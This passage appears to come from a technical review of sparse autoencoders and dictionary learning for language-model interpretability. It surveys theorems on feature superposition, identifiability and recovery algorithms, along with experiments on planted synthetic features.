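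The parameter limit caps the number of features for the network as a whole, not for each layer separately. Transformer layers add their outputs to a running sum, so an activation can contain features computed by any earlier layer. For all 6.7 billion parameters, the counting formula gives a limit of about 250 million features at one bit per parameter and 3.5 billion at 16 bits. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimator of how many features a network computes. The theorem supports this as an upper limit for flexible architectures, but a trained network may compute far fewer features.

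A very wide SAE could also find features that the network doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs linearly readable. Later layers need not use these ANDs, so Hänni and colleagues advise caution about how many SAE features play a role in the network's computation.

### Refining an estimate over several layers

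The argument for loose packing assumes that a feature must be readable in one step. Vompa replies that transformers can implement iterative sparse recovery, so language models could pack features too densely for a standard SAE to read. This reply relies on a theorem by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery*.

Iterative recovery starts with an estimate x̂, calculates the part of y that it fails to explain, and uses that remainder to correct it:

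new x̂ = soft threshold of (x̂ + W(y − Ax̂))

The soft threshold shrinks every value towards zero. In learned versions of the method, W and the threshold are set by training. Liu and colleagues construct a transformer in which each layer performs one step of the method, with attention making the linear correction and the ReLU neurons applying the threshold. The error bound shrinks exponentially with the number of layers.

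In their task, the prompt supplies the rows of A and the corresponding entries of y, and the transformer has to infer x and predict the next entry of y. This differs from reading superposed features inside a network. The transformer keeps its estimate of x in separate coordinates, one for each entry of x, so its internal vectors have 2m + 2 dimensions. A million features would require about two million dimensions, compared with 4,096 in the example.

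The theorem also requires on the order of k² log m measurements. The worst-case guarantee for one-pass reading has the same scaling, while compressed sensing needs only on the order of k log(m/k). The theorem therefore doesn't show that a transformer can recover codes at the densities that basis pursuit allows.

The correction layers of Hänni and colleagues refine features while they remain in superposition, but the interference starts at only about 1/√d, so the features must already be easy to read. Neither construction shows or rules out a network using features that are too dense for one linear reading. A network could, for example, store features densely in one layer and make them readable several layers later, where an SAE would have a better chance of finding them.

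### What trained networks have been shown to do

Liu and colleagues trained two 12-layer transformers on problems with 20 possible features, 3 active ones and 10 measurements. Both predicted more accurately than the standard iterative algorithms. This shows that transformers can learn to solve small sparse recovery problems from a prompt, but we can't tell from prediction error which algorithm they use.

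Small trained networks provide some evidence of computation in superposition. An early experiment trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network outperformed a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of the features in the training target. According to Shi and colleagues, the advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

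*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Shi and colleagues report that the network then assigned each feature to a small set of 5 to 7 neurons, with each neuron serving 10 to 12 features. Replacing the learned weights with hand-designed codes of the same kind gave a loss only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high, which is good evidence that this description of the network is right. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their routing method in small networks trained by gradient descent.

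In larger models, we can test whether training arranges feature directions to make linear reading easier. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, examined 24 SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from a language model. Even with the best linear readout, all 40 had more interference than random matrices of the same shape. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model came much closer to the random level, so the excess reflects what the model had learned. If the decoders resemble the network's true dictionary, this is evidence against training making features unusually easy to read.

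Layers also appear to correct one another. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running sum in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, adjacent contributions partly opposed each other, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, far from the typical 0.0156 between random directions. The effect appeared during pretraining, and when they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction.

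Iterative recovery would produce corrections of this kind, but so would a layer that erases information the network no longer needs. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones. If so, an SAE trained on a single layer would also have to represent the features the next layer is about to remove, which would raise the active count k.

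## Theorems on learning the feature directions from data

In the running example (d = 4,096 and m = 1,000,000), basis pursuit can recover about k = 250 active features, but it must be given the million feature directions, which an SAE has to learn. Enough data can determine these directions even when k is much larger than 250. However, the fast algorithms that provably find them usually need k to be below the square root of d, which is 64 here.

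### What counts as recovery

Since activations never reveal the order or scale of A's columns, the theorems ask for *recovery up to order and scale*, which means that the learned dictionary D satisfies

D = APΛ

Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales them. In an SAE with unit-length decoder columns, the length fixes the scale and the non-negative latents fix the sign, so only the order is ambiguous.

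Recovery can fail because of the data, the objective or the algorithm. The activations may fit several dictionaries equally well, so no method could pick the right one. A wrong dictionary may score better on the training objective than the true one. Or the true dictionary may score best, but the algorithm may not find it.

### When only one dictionary fits

*On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gives conditions under which a set of activations determines its dictionary. The spark of A must exceed 2k, which is also the condition for unique codes when A is known. The data must contain at least k + 1 activations from every possible support, with no accidental linear dependencies among them. The theorem rules out only competing dictionaries that also have spark above 2k. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*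 (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removes this restriction and shows that, given suitable data, any dictionary with m columns that gives every activation a k-sparse code must equal A up to the order and scale of its columns.

Their proof shows why the variety of supports matters. Suppose another dictionary B also gives every activation a k-sparse code, and take many activations with the same support S in A. B has finitely many possible supports, so with enough activations, at least k of them also share a support in B. These k activations span the same k-dimensional space as the columns of A in S, so the corresponding columns of B must span it too. For k = 2, B therefore has a pair of columns in the plane of a₁ and a₂, and another pair in the plane of a₁ and a₃. The two planes meet only in the line through a₁, and comparing all such planes shows that B must have a column on that line.

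If the strengths are random, k + 1 activations per support are enough. The total is (k + 1) · C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. In the running example, this is 1.5 × 10¹² activations for k = 2 and 5 × 10²⁸ for k = 5. By comparison, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained SAEs for a Llama model on about 123 million activations. Fewer than (k + 1) · C(m, k) activations are probably enough, since Hillar and Sommer point to computer experiments that succeeded with less data.

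Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, require only that, for each feature i, the observed supports containing i share only i, rather than that every support occur. They call this the singleton intersection property. If we arrange the features in a circle, the m supports made of k consecutive features have this property. So do the 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of a square grid of a million features, with 1,000 features active at a time. However, each support must then occur in many more activations. For k = 2, a circle of a million features needs 5 × 10¹⁷ activations in total.

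Their theorem also allows for noise, with an error in the directions at most proportional to the noise, and it can hold without the full spark condition. One example has six features in five dimensions, where a₁ to a₅ are perpendicular and a₆ = a₁ + a₃ + a₅. Two-feature codes are not always unique, because a₆ − a₁ = a₃ + a₅. But if the only pairs ever active are (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5), (5,6) and (6,1), the data still determine all six directions.

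The SAE width n rarely equals m, and the theorem covers this case too. If n is smaller than m, no dictionary can give all the activations k-sparse codes. If n is larger and each feature belongs to r of the observed supports, the guarantee covers only

m − (r − 1)(n − m)

features. In the circle with k = 5, each feature belongs to five supports, so every surplus latent removes four features from the guarantee. The theorem promises 60% of the features when the SAE is 10% too wide, and none when it is 25% too wide. A wider SAE may still find them all, but these conditions don't ensure it.

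These theorems assume that the network's dictionary is suitable. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove that a classifier's dictionary can satisfy the spark condition because its task does. In their model, the features are k-sparse and the labels depend on them only through a compressed measurement A\*x, where A\* has spark above 2k. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, then at every global minimum of the training loss, the part of the activation that the classifier uses is linear in the features, and its matrix has the same spark as A\*. If the network has fewer dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, so y = Ax no longer holds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that recovery is robust to noise, and it doesn't show that predicting language is such a task.

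Random directions have spark d + 1, so with enough varied activations the dictionary is unique for k up to d/2, or 2,048 in the example. Any smaller limit on k must come from too little data, dependence between features, the objective, or the algorithm.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose two features with perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ are always active together, with strengths that vary independently between 1 and 2. Consider two other unit vectors:

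b₁ = (2a₁ + a₂)/√5

b₂ = (a₁ + 2a₂)/√5

They reproduce every activation exactly, because

x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ = (√5/3)(2x₁ − x₂)b₁ + (√5/3)(2x₂ − x₁)b₂

Neither strength is ever more than twice the other, so both new coefficients are non-negative. The wrong dictionary never uses more than two latents, and its coefficients always sum to 25% less than the true strengths, so its L1 penalty is lower. If the two strengths were always equal, a single latent in the direction a₁ + a₂ would be enough, and a penalty on the number of latents would also be lower for a wrong dictionary.

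More data of the same kind can't separate the two features, because every observed support that contains feature 1 also contains feature 2. The supports therefore violate the singleton intersection property, and the data determine only the plane that the two directions span. Separating the features would require inputs where one occurs without the other, or information from outside the activations.

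Language has many one-sided versions of this problem. Let a₁ stand for "dog" and a₂ for "border collie", which is active only when "dog" is. Dogs of other breeds reveal a₁, but a₂ remains uncertain, since for any number t

x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ = (x₁ − tx₂)a₁ + x₂(a₂ + ta₁)

If both strengths are 1 and t = 1, the first term disappears. For border collies, one latent for "dog and border collie" then replaces two, and the "dog" latent stays off. Interpretability researchers call this *feature absorption*. The true dictionary reconstructs the activations just as well but needs more active latents, so the wrong dictionary scores better on the objective.

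### Exact recovery for square dictionaries

Uniqueness theorems don't provide a practical way to find the dictionary. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the case without superposition, where m = d and A is invertible.

The activations form the columns of a matrix Y, and the codes form the columns of X, so Y = AX. Each row of X records one feature's strength across all the activations. Because A is invertible, every row of X is a linear combination of the rows of Y. With enough random sparse codes, the rows of X are also the sparsest such combinations. The algorithm searches for them with linear programs that minimise the sum of absolute values, much like basis pursuit.

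The Er-SpUD algorithm works for k up to order √d, using on the order of d² log² d activations. Adamczak (2016), in *A Note on the Sample Complexity of the Er-SpUD Algorithm*, showed that order d log d activations are enough for a version of the algorithm. Deterministic uniqueness theorems for complete dictionaries also avoid the astronomical activation counts. According to *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, between order m and order m³ well-placed activations can suffice, depending on how many entries of each code are zero.

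The square-root limit on k came from the earlier algorithm. *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) gives a different polynomial-time method for square dictionaries that works when k is proportional to d.

This approach fails under superposition, when m is larger than d. The rows of Y then span at most d dimensions, so they can't produce all m independent rows of X. A one-pass encoder can't recover every feature exactly for the same reason.

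### Overcomplete dictionaries and the square root of d

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2014) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for m larger than d. The algorithm first looks for pairs of activations that share an active feature, then groups activations by shared feature and estimates each feature's direction from its group.

The need to recognise these pairs limits k. The inner product of two activations is a sum of k² terms, one for each pairing of a feature in one activation with a feature in the other. A shared feature at strength 1 contributes 1. Each of the other terms is an overlap between different directions, typically about 1/√d in size, and if their signs are random they add up to about k/√d. A shared feature therefore stands out only if k is well below √d. In the running example, the sum of the other terms already has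 a standard deviation of 0.5 when k is 32. The theorem allows k up to order 1/(μ log d), where μ is the coherence, and also requires k to be slightly below √m.

A later algorithm, from *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra, 2015), resembles SAE training more closely. It estimates each code in one pass, by multiplying the activation by the transposed dictionary and applying a threshold, and then uses the reconstruction error to adjust the dictionary. Arora et al. prove that it converges if m is at most proportional to d and the starting dictionary is close to the true one, and they give a separate procedure for finding such a starting dictionary. The limit on k is again of order 1/(μ log d).

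Slower algorithms can handle larger k. *Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2015) gives an algorithm that works for k up to a small constant fraction of m when m is proportional to d. Its running time is then m^(O(log m)), which grows faster than any polynomial. The running time becomes polynomial if k is at most m^(1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0. This still allows k far above √d, so the square-root limit comes from the simpler algorithms rather than from the data.

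| Result | Dictionary | Largest k | Activations needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit | Known, Gaussian | about d/(2 ln(m/k)) | 1 | Polynomial |
| Hillar and Sommer | Spark above 2k | d/2 | (k + 1) · C(m, k) | No algorithm |
| Spielman, Wang and Wright | m = d, invertible | order √d | order d² log² d | Polynomial |
| Sun, Qu and Wright | m = d, invertible | order d | Polynomial | Polynomial |
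| Arora, Ge and Moitra | Low coherence, m > d | order 1/(μ log d), below √m | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra | Low coherence, m of order d | order 1/(μ log d) | about mk per step, ignoring logarithms | about md per activation in each step |
| Barak, Kelner and Steurer | m of order d | small fraction of m | at most the running time | m^(O(log m)) |

The fast algorithms for learning overcomplete dictionaries need d to grow roughly like k², while recovery with a known dictionary needs only about k log(m/k). The learning theorem bounds k by an unspecified constant times 1/(μ ln d). At d = 4,096, 1/(μ ln d) is 7.7 for the lowest possible coherence and 1.1 for a random dictionary. Without the constant, these values can't be used as limits, but they do show how the bound grows with d. If d quadruples to 16,384 and m stays at a million, the number of active features allowed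 by 2k ln(m/k) = d for a known dictionary rises from 246 to about 1,220, while the learning bound at the lowest possible coherence rises by a factor of only 1.7.

These algorithms also assume that features activate almost independently of each other. The dog and border collie example violates this assumption, so a faster computer or a better algorithm of this type wouldn't solve it.

### What the SAE objective rewards

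Theorems about the objective give conditions under which the true dictionary is a minimum of the training loss. Classical results often show only that it is a local minimum. Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* studies when this holds for K-SVD, a widely used dictionary learning algorithm. A local result is useful only if training starts near the true dictionary. This one also assumes symmetric random coefficients, whereas SAE latents are non-negative.

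Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an SAE directly. In their model, each feature is independently zero with probability S and positive otherwise, and no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The SAE has no offsets or sparsity penalty, and its encoder is the transpose of its decoder. They state that if the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons, the true dictionary minimises the reconstruction loss. The latents can still be wrong, as two of their examples show:

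| Feature directions in two dimensions | True code | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| One alone, two opposite each other | (0.5, 1, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| Three at 120 degrees | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

In the first example, the strongest feature shrinks from 1 to 0.2 and the third vanishes, yet the reconstruction is perfect. When the decoder is correct, the loss equals ‖A(x − z)‖², so any error in the code that A maps to zero adds nothing to it. Cui and colleagues propose narrowing this gap by giving less weight to the activation coordinates that mix more features.

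Only some of the errors in these examples are due to the encoder. With two opposite features, adding the same amount to both strengths leaves the activation unchanged, so no method can recover the true values. In the triangle, basis pursuit would return (0.4, 0.2, 0). It also loses the third feature but keeps the second, so only the loss of the second feature is due to the one-pass encoder.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery as S approaches 1. In that limit, almost every activation that contains any feature contains exactly one, so no other feature interferes with it. This condition is sufficient for recovery, and their examples of failure have every feature active in a space with fewer dimensions than features. They don't show that ten active features among nearly perpendicular directions would shrink noticeably. The model also covers little superposition, because at most 2d directions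 (8,192 when d = 4,096) can have pairwise non-positive inner products.

Another problem with leaving out the sparsity penalty is that a ReLU SAE with 2d latents can reproduce every activation exactly, whatever the features are. It can do this with one latent for each of any d perpendicular directions and one for each opposite direction. Rotating the directions gives another perfect solution, so Cui and colleagues' theorem that the true dictionary is the *only* minimum when n = m can't hold for a ReLU SAE with m = 2d and d of at least two. TopK with one active latent excludes these solutions.

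### Spurious minima and absorption

Tang and colleagues examine this ambiguity for a wider family of SAEs, with separate encoders and decoders. They replace the training loss with an approximation that counts only activations with a single active feature. Its value is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each feature direction on its own:

aᵢ = Dσ(Eaᵢ) for every feature i

If the SAE may use several latents for one feature, many dictionaries can satisfy this equation, including some that contain none of the true directions. If it may use only one latent, a decoder column must be parallel to aᵢ. In this model, the ambiguity at zero loss therefore comes from allowing more latents than active features.

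The approximation limits where the results apply. If each feature is active with probability at most 1 − S, the theorem bounds the error of the approximate loss by C · m²(1 − S)², where C is the largest squared reconstruction error. The average number of active features is at most m(1 − S), and the bound is informative only when m(1 − S) is well below one, which means that most activations contain no features.

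Training can also stop at a dictionary that isn't the best one. Tang and colleagues prove that the approximate loss has many *partial minima*, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss as long as the pattern of active latents stays the same. In one example, two features have perpendicular directions in two dimensions. Latent 1 responds to both and outputs their average, while latent 2 never fires. The loss is 1, although giving each feature its own latent would reduce it to 0. Latent 2 receives no gradient because it is always off, so ordinary training can't repair it. Tang and colleagues also trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B and found that reinitialising such dead latents during training lowered the final loss, which fits this explanation.

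A partial minimum need not be a local minimum, since changing the encoder and decoder together may still reduce the loss. The existence of many bad solutions also doesn't show that training usually ends in one. TopK SAEs still recovered 85% of the features on the synthetic benchmark, which had about ten active features per input.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption in a similar way. They treat a parent concept such as "dog" as a group of breeds that share a latent. They prove that if an encoder can produce this pattern, another can produce a pattern in which one breed has its own latent and the rest share the old one. The second pattern has a partial minimum too, so training could get stuck there. In the dog and border collie example, "dog" has its own direction, and absorption gives a sparser code with perfect reconstruction. A better optimiser might escape the partial minimum, but in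 the border collie example it would only make the sparser, wrong solution easier to find.

### A training method with a recovery proof

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) prove that one SAE training method finds all the features under a simple data model. In this model, the feature directions are Gaussian, every activation has exactly k active features of equal strength, and every set of k features is equally likely to be active. k stays fixed as m grows.

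Bias Adaptation trains the weights by gradient descent but sets the offsets separately. It lowers a latent's offset if the latent fires on more than a target fraction p of the inputs, and raises it if the latent hardly ever fires. The theorem requires p to be at least of order 1/m, which is close to the frequency k/m of a single feature, and at most the smallest of roughly m^(−(1+1/k)/2), m^(−2/k) and d/m. If p is in this range and there are enough latents, every feature direction matches some latent almost perfectly after a constant number of training steps.

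The required width is roughly of order m · p^(−k). The exponent comes from the probability that a latent's random starting direction overlaps enough with a feature for that feature alone to make the latent fire. A latent that fires on a fraction p of inputs has a threshold t standard deviations above its average, where p is about exp(−t²/2). Each feature supplies only 1/√k of the activation, so it can push the latent over the threshold by itself only if its overlap with the latent is about √k · t standard deviations above average. A random starting direction has this much overlap with probability about exp(−kt²/2), or p^k.

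For k = 3 in the running example, p can be at most about 10⁻⁴, and the formula then requires about 10¹⁸ latents. Chen and colleagues recovered 65,536 features in simulations with k = 3 using only about 262,000 latents, so the theorem greatly overstates the width needed for training. For language models, they use several groups of latents with different target frequencies, because some features are much more common than others. The theorem covers a single group, though they say it extends to several. It also assumes uniformly random supports, which exclude features that always occur together, so it gives no guarantee against the merged and absorbed directions that can score better on the objective.

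## Experiments with planted features

An SAE can fail because its decoder contains the wrong directions, or because its encoder activates the wrong latents even though the directions are right. Nobody can separate these errors on a language model, because its features are unknown. Researchers therefore also train SAEs on synthetic activations. They choose a dictionary A of planted features, draw sparse codes x, compute y = Ax and give the SAE only y. They can then check the decoder against A and the latents against x.

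### Scoring directions and codes separately

The score for the directions is the cosine similarity between decoder columns and true columns. The score for the codes is the correlation, across many inputs, between a latent and a feature's strength. In both cases, an algorithm first pairs latents with features to maximize the total score. Researchers call the average over the pairs the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) in both cases, so "code MCC" below means the average for the codes.

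Neither score is zero for an SAE that has learned nothing. For example, the best one-to-one pairing between two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions has an average cosine similarity of about 0.6.

A low code MCC can come from wrong directions, wrong latents or both. To find out which, researchers can give an encoder the true dictionary, or keep a trained decoder and replace its encoder with per-input inference of the codes.

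### Inference by repeated correction

Most of the per-input methods in these experiments start with a code h = 0 and improve it in small steps. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, is the basic form of the iterative recovery in Liu and colleagues' transformer. Each step adds ηDᵀ(y − Dh) to h and then shrinks the entries toward zero, where the step size η is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. Repeating this step minimizes the squared error plus an L1 penalty. FISTA is a faster version that starts each step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change.

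The three features at 120 degrees show why repetition helps. For the code (1, 0.2, 0), the one-pass encoder missed the second feature, because interference from the first pushed its latent below zero. With η = 2/3, no negative strengths and a negligible penalty, ISTA produces

(0.6, 0, 0) → (0.8, 0, 0) → (0.87, 0.07, 0) → (0.91, 0.11, 0) → …

and approaches the true code. The second feature appears once the method has explained enough of the first.

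Iterative hard thresholding (IHT) makes the same correction, then keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. It needs a value for k but doesn't shrink the entries it keeps. With k = 2 and negative values set to zero, it goes through the same steps in this example.

Matching pursuit chooses features one at a time, as orthogonal matching pursuit does, but it doesn't refit the strengths afterwards. It uses each chosen column's inner product with the remainder as that feature's strength. In the example it returns (0.9, 0.15, 0), which has the right support but slightly wrong strengths. If two directions have inner product ρ, the first strength is off by ρ times the true second strength, and the second is 1 − ρ² times its true value.

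These methods can also serve as encoders. *Unrolling* an algorithm means running a fixed number of its steps as layers of a network and training through them. In LISTA, or learned ISTA, 10 to 20 trained layers can match more than 100 steps of FISTA, according to *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Vompa's IHT-SAE refines the output of a TopK encoder with IHT steps that use the decoder's columns and learned step sizes.

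Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced MP-SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. It unrolls matching pursuit and has no separate encoder weights. They designed it for hierarchical features, where it can first choose a broad concept and then fit a narrower one to the remainder of the input. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the remainder is perpendicular to the column just chosen. It need not be perpendicular to columns chosen earlier, but Costa and colleagues found that it often nearly is.

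### Known codes, a known dictionary and neither

O'Neill and colleagues planted 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active on each input. They compared a standard SAE with three alternatives: sparse coding, their hybrid of an SAE decoder and per-input optimisation, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, which has at least one extra hidden layer.

The first experiment tested encoders trained directly on the true codes, without a dictionary. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units reached a code MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE's. In the second experiment, which fixed the decoder to the true dictionary, the MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and per-input optimisation starting from the SAE's latents scored highest.

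Finally, the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary from 1,024 activations. Sparse coding's code MCC was more than 10% higher than any other method's. Sparse coding and the MLP also learned directions about 10% better than the SAE's. But the hybrid, which was best when given the true dictionary, now did about as well as the SAE whose decoder it used.

In theory, this setting is hard even with a known dictionary. When d is half of m, Donoho and Tanner's threshold for recovering most signed codes by basis pursuit is k = 0.385d, or 3.1 active features in eight dimensions. With three active features, the experiment is just below that threshold, and at such small sizes the change from success to failure is gradual.

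O'Neill and colleagues also varied the number of features and dimensions, with 3 or 9 features active. Sparse coding beat the SAE in almost every setting, and its lead was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts recovery. This is consistent with the theorems, since no method can find the codes with too few dimensions. The MLP did about as well as the SAE, and slightly better when there were more dimensions.

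The larger run had 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, with 20 active, and 500,000 activations. Recovery should be possible at this size, since about 181 dimensions are needed according to the formula 2k ln(m/k) + 5k/4. But for a one-pass encoder, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.32 when the directions are random and typical strengths are about 1. If each latent reads its own feature's direction, a threshold of 0.5 would let through about 56 inactive features per input. The gap between the MLPs and the SAE was indeed slightly larger than in the small run. This run only tested encoders trained on the true codes, so it provides no evidence about sparse coding or dictionary learning at that size.

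In another variation, feature frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, in which a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so some features were much more common than others. With known codes, the MLPs' code MCC rose from about 0.6 to 0.8. When the methods had to learn everything, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. This is probably partly because common features make the codes easier to predict, while rare features provide few examples for learning their directions. Sparse coding was still the best method, but by a smaller margin.

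The sparse coding in these comparisons used a simple gradient-based method. O'Neill and colleagues also tried a standard dictionary learning program that solves the penalised problem exactly for each input. It recovered both the codes and the directions much better. The main results therefore probably understate what per-input inference can do.

The signs of the strengths also affect the scores. The strengths came from a normal distribution, so half were negative, but a ReLU latent can't be negative. An encoder that returned every positive strength exactly and zero for every negative one would have a code MCC of only about 0.73. An MLP that ends in a ReLU has the same limit, so the limit can't explain its lead over the SAE.

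### Withheld combinations of features

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tested whether methods could handle new combinations of familiar features. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. They trained a classifier on each method's codes to tell whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5.

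A linear probe on the activation can fail this test even if it is perfect in training. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, feature 1 might occur with feature 2 but never with feature 3 during training. A probe vector that is perpendicular to a₂ and reads feature 1 correctly has an inner product of −1 with a₃, so its output is x₁ − x₃. In training, this equals x₁ whenever feature 1 is active. If features 1 and 3 are both active, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe detects only a quarter of the cases where x₁ is above 0.5. Its accuracy is 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Per-input inference recovers x₁ exactly because it doesn't rely on which features occurred together in training.

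For 50, 100 and 200 features, with 3, 5 or 10 active, they varied the number of dimensions and ran FISTA with the true dictionary. The code MCC rose steeply to nearly 1 at around

d = 2k ln(m/k)

The working figure of 250 active features in the running example comes from this formula. For 10 active features out of 100, the formula gives 46 dimensions. The experiment supports a constant of about 2 but doesn't determine it precisely, and the theoretical constant is lower at such small sizes. By Donoho and Tanner's threshold, 50 dimensions are enough for 19 active features out of 100, which corresponds to a constant of 1.6.

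The SAEs also improved with more dimensions, but their code MCC levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5. Barin Pacela and colleagues then increased the number of features to 10,000, keeping 10 active and setting the number of dimensions by the formula. They compared FISTA with the true dictionary, FISTA with a dictionary it learned by alternating between codes and directions, and several kinds of SAE. The main results depend strongly on the setting:

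| Setting | Method | Code MCC | Accuracy on withheld combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 10,000 features | FISTA, true dictionary | at least 0.95 (at least 0.83 in the paper's conclusion) | about 0.97 |
| Up to 500 features | FISTA, learned dictionary | about 0.75–0.95 | 0.92 |
| Up to 500 features | Linear probe | – | 0.83 |
| 10,000 features | FISTA, learned dictionary | about 0.3 | below the linear probe |
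| 100 features, at least 1,000 activations | FISTA, learned dictionary | about 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 100 features, at least 1,000 activations | Linear probe | – | 0.68 |
| 100 features, varied amounts of data | ReLU and TopK SAEs | levels off at 0.35–0.45 | below the linear probe |
| 100 features, 100,000 activations | JumpReLU SAE | below 0.1 | below the linear probe |
| Various sizes | FISTA, frozen SAE decoder | about 0.15–0.4 | no consistent gain over the SAE |

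The last row matters most for the dispute about SAEs. Barin Pacela and colleagues kept each trained decoder and replaced the encoder with FISTA, and the codes hardly improved. Starting FISTA from the SAE's latents made no difference, since FISTA solves the same problem from either starting point. They concluded that the limiting factor is the dictionary, not the encoder.

### An exception with a good decoder

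With 100 features, the TopK SAE has a code MCC of 0.35–0.45 in one experiment, but elsewhere its decoder reaches about 0.87. The lower score most likely comes from TopK's own encoder and the higher one from using FISTA to find the codes with the same decoder, because a run that uses FISTA this way starts at that higher score.

Other measurements suggest that the encoder was the weaker part of this SAE. The TopK decoder's columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, but only about half of the latents that the encoder activated were correct. Per-input inference about doubled the SAE's score.

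With 100 planted features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs switched on about 90% of their latents on every input, although only 10 features were active. The activations had just 47 dimensions, so 90 latents can reproduce nearly any activation even if their directions are wrong. Training therefore put little pressure on the latents to match the planted features. The SAEs' sparsity penalty was 10⁻⁴, a thousandth of FISTA's.

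With 5,000 features, all the methods that had to learn the dictionary failed. Their average cosine similarity with the true directions was only 0.2–0.35, and a random dictionary would score about 0.3 if the dimensions followed the same formula. Barin Pacela and colleagues take this as evidence that dictionary learning doesn't scale. But they trained on only 5,000 activations, in which each feature occurred about ten times. An SAE with 5,000 latents could use the training activations as its decoder columns and reproduce each one with a single latent, so a wrong dictionary could give sparser codes than the true one. They varied the amount of data only for 100 features, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of features from the effect of too little data.

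In a separate test, adding capacity to the encoder didn't fix its failure on a new combination of features. Barin Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder of an SAE for three features in two dimensions. The SAE recovered the codes almost perfectly for the pairs of features it had seen in training, but it assigned every activation from the withheld pair to one of the familiar pairs. An MLP encoder's advantage on familiar data, such as O'Neill and colleagues found, may therefore disappear on new combinations.

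### IHT-SAE and MP-SAE with 1,024 features

Vompa compared SAEs that use better inference both during and after training. The data had 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, with up to 49 active at once. Each active feature's strength was 0.1 plus the absolute value of a normal draw, so that none was too faint to detect. Each SAE trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,024 activations, with either no noise or noise at a tenth of the signal's power.

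At this size, solving 2k ln(m/k) = 128 gives a limit of about 15 active features for per-input inference. Vompa's guarantee for one-pass reading, with an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, covers only one active feature. Repeated correction could therefore help considerably.

Vompa ran IHT-SAE and MP-SAE for 1 to 32 steps and plotted the F1 score of the support each one found. The F1 score combines the share of chosen latents that are correct with the share of active features that the SAE finds. Vompa concludes that IHT-SAE recovers features beyond the limits of linear reading. MP-SAE adds one feature per step, so the number of steps should ideally equal the number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. IHT-SAE's step count doesn't have to match that number, because IHT-SAE can revise all its choices at every step and TopK only limits how many it keeps.

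Each SAE also learned its own dictionary, so a higher F1 score could come from better directions, better inference or both. Vompa suggests that the best method depends on the strengths, and that matching pursuit works well when they fall off steeply.

Vompa also tested how much a network could help a one-pass reader by adjusting how strongly it writes each feature. If interference will lower a feature's reading by 1, the network can write the feature more strongly to compensate. An optimiser that chose all the strengths together made the active features easier to separate from the inactive ones. A trained network might do something similar, which would make its features easier to read than random codes suggest.

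### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Two larger tests from 2026 provide evidence on whether better inference leads to better dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct width and L0.

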